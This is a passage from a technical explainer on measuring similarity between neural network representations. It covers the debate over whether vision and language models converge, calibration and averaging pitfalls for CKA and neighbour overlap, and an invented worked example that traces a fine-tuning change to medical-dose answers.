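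Researchers can usually swap layers directly between a base model and its fine-tuned version, as described earlier, without training a map that could hide a difference between them. If the swapped model performs poorly, they can then train a map to test whether the representation has only rotated.

### Are large models' representations converging?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main evidence was mutual nearest-neighbour overlap between vision models and language models. They gave images to the vision models and the matching captions to the language models, and found that more capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

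*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeated the comparison with 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 pairs of models, using the highest score over all pairs of layers. Linear CKA also rose with language ability, but the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For Procrustes distance it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but finds little evidence that their overall layouts converge.

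*From Plato to Aristotle* examines why the measures disagree. If every distance between inputs is the same in two networks, the order of the distances and each input's neighbours must also be the same, but the reverse isn't true. Neighbour overlap is therefore a weaker requirement than CKA. Uneven stretching can lower CKA even when the order of the distances stays the same.

The paper tested whether uneven stretching explained the conflict in 136 pairs of real vision and language models. It first fitted a straight-line relation between the two models' squared distances, then allowed any curve that kept their order. The curve typically explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch. The order of many distances differs between the two models, so the data don't support stretching as an explanation.

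The calibration procedure mattered more. For linear CKA, the pair of layers with the highest chance baseline sets the threshold for the highest score, even if a different pair has that score. In an invented example, a small model's best score is 0.30 and its highest baseline is 0.10. A larger model's best score is 0.36, but one of its layers spreads its variance over many more directions, which raises the highest baseline to 0.25. With these baselines as thresholds, the calibrated score falls from 0.22 for the small model to 0.15 for the larger one, although the raw score rises.

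The same pattern appeared in real model families. The table gives the rank correlation between language-model size and the highest CKA score over all layers, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Language-model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the raw score grew faster than the threshold, so the trend remained. In every family, calibration changed the trends of neighbour overlap and debiased CKA by at most 0.06, since their chance baselines don't depend on the layer. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. The loss of the CKA trend therefore comes at least partly from taking the maximum over layers before calibrating. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA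 had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend on their own.

Neighbour overlap also depends on such choices. Before calculating it, Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations and scaled each input's activations to length 1. Removing the clipping changed the correlation between overlap and model size at the middle layers of BLOOMZ from 0.84 to −0.92, and the correlation for CKA from 0.70 to −1.00.

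The number of inputs also affects the overlap. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke et al., 2026) found that overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on larger sets of inputs unless $k$ grows too. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, median vision-language overlap with $k=10$ fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. Over the same range, overlap between language models that differed only in their random seed hardly changed. Adding images brings the ten nearest neighbours closer to each input, so the measure tests finer distinctions. Chance overlap fell even faster, so vision-language overlap rose from about 2.3 times chance to about 14 times. When $k$ increased in proportion to the number of images, the overlap stayed almost constant.

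Vision and language models share more neighbours than chance would produce, but only a small fraction of their closest ones. It is still unclear whether their overall layouts are converging, because the answer changes with the choice of layer, the calibration and the treatment of extreme activations.

### Averages, ranks and profiles

Averaging two measures with different invariances can hide what each one detects. In the earlier table of changes to $X$, stretching it into $Y$ gave a mean CCA of 1 and a linear CKA of 0.47, while deleting the weaker direction of $X$ gave 0.50 and 0.97. The average is 0.74 in both cases, although stretching lost no information and deletion removed a direction. Calibrating the scores first wouldn't solve this, because the two measures would still be insensitive to different changes.

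Averaging can also count the same evidence twice. *Structure over Geometry* (You et al., 2026) used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, as evidence of global convergence. *From Plato to Aristotle* found that about 88% of the links shared by a vision model and a language model joined an input to its nearest neighbour. An average of tree overlap and nearest-neighbour overlap would therefore mostly count the nearest neighbours twice.

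Combining ranks avoids the problem of different scales but makes the result depend on which models are in the study. Suppose one measure ranks model A as more similar to the base model than model B, and another ranks B above A. A and B each have a rank total of 3. Now add model C, which the first measure ranks last and the second ranks between B and A. The totals become 4 for A and 3 for B, so B now ranks as more similar to the base model, although neither A nor B has changed.

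Published studies do combine scores in ways that are easier to interpret. Ciernik and colleagues averaged scores over image data sets, and each average has a clear meaning because it uses a single measure. The ReSi benchmark uses average ranks to compare the measures themselves, not pairs of networks. Even so, a single overall rank would hide how much CKA's rank varied between language, images and graphs.

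Researchers can report the scores separately, as a profile, because an average would hide the disagreement between them. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* reports linear CKA alongside dimension-wise correlation, which compares each neuron with the one in the same position in the other model. If CKA is high and dimension-wise correlation is low, the representation may have rotated or its neurons may have changed places.

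If a project needs a single yes-or-no answer, researchers can require every score in the profile to pass its own threshold. *From Plato to Aristotle* treats such joint requirements as separate criteria. Unlike an average, a joint requirement has a clear meaning, because a high score on one measure can't compensate for a low score on another. Researchers still have to justify each threshold.

### A worked reconciliation

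The numbers in this example are invented. A team compares one layer of a fine-tuned language model with the same layer of its base model on 5,000 prompts. As controls, the team trains the base model on ordinary conversations three times, with different seeds and the same number of steps.

| Measure (each model against the base) | Fine-tuned model | Three controls |
|---|---|---|
| Relative weight distance | 2% | 2% |
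| Linear CKA | 0.995 | 0.994 to 0.998 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 of the median | 0.80 | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.78 | 0.84 to 0.86 |

The weight distance and linear CKA suggest that little happened, while RBF CKA suggests otherwise. The team works through six checks.

1. **Is it the right base model?** The cosine between the two sets of weights is 0.9998, so it probably is. A cosine near 0 would point to the wrong base model, and the team would have to start again with the correct one.

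2. **Is the gap larger than the baselines explain?** Shuffling the prompts gives RBF CKA a threshold of 0.30, so the calibrated score is 0.71, compared with at least 0.93 for the controls. Doubling the number of prompts barely changes either figure. The gap therefore reflects something specific to this fine-tuning. If the controls had also scored about 0.80, the low RBF score would be a normal effect of this much training.

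3. **Do a few prompts dominate linear CKA?** Without the 20 prompts that have the longest centred activations, it is still 0.994. The overall layout really is almost unchanged. A fall to 0.80 would mean that those few prompts had hidden a broad change in the layer, and the two versions of CKA would no longer conflict.

4. **Did the neighbours change, or only the distances?** Neighbour overlap is below the range of the controls, so some prompts have new neighbours. If it had matched the controls, the likely explanation would be that fine-tuning stretched some distances more than others without changing which prompts are close together.

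5. **Which prompts changed?** For 500 questions about medicines, the average overlap is 0.15, while for the other 4,500 prompts it is 0.85. Leaving out the medical questions raises RBF CKA to 0.96. The change is therefore concentrated in one subject. A similar drop in every category would instead suggest a general rearrangement of fine detail.

6. **Does the change affect behaviour?** The fine-tuned model recommends a specific dose in 60% of its answers to the medical questions, and the base model does so in 10%. When the fine-tuned model's later layers receive the base model's activations from this layer, the figure falls to 15%. This supports the conclusion that changes at or before this layer produce most of the new behaviour. If the figure had stayed near 60%, changes in the later layers would be enough to produce it. If the two models had given similar answers from the start, the team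 could conclude only that the new arrangement had no visible effect on these questions.

In this example, none of the original scores was wrong. Fine-tuning changed the weights and the overall layout of the prompts only slightly, but it rearranged the medical questions and made the model more likely to recommend doses.
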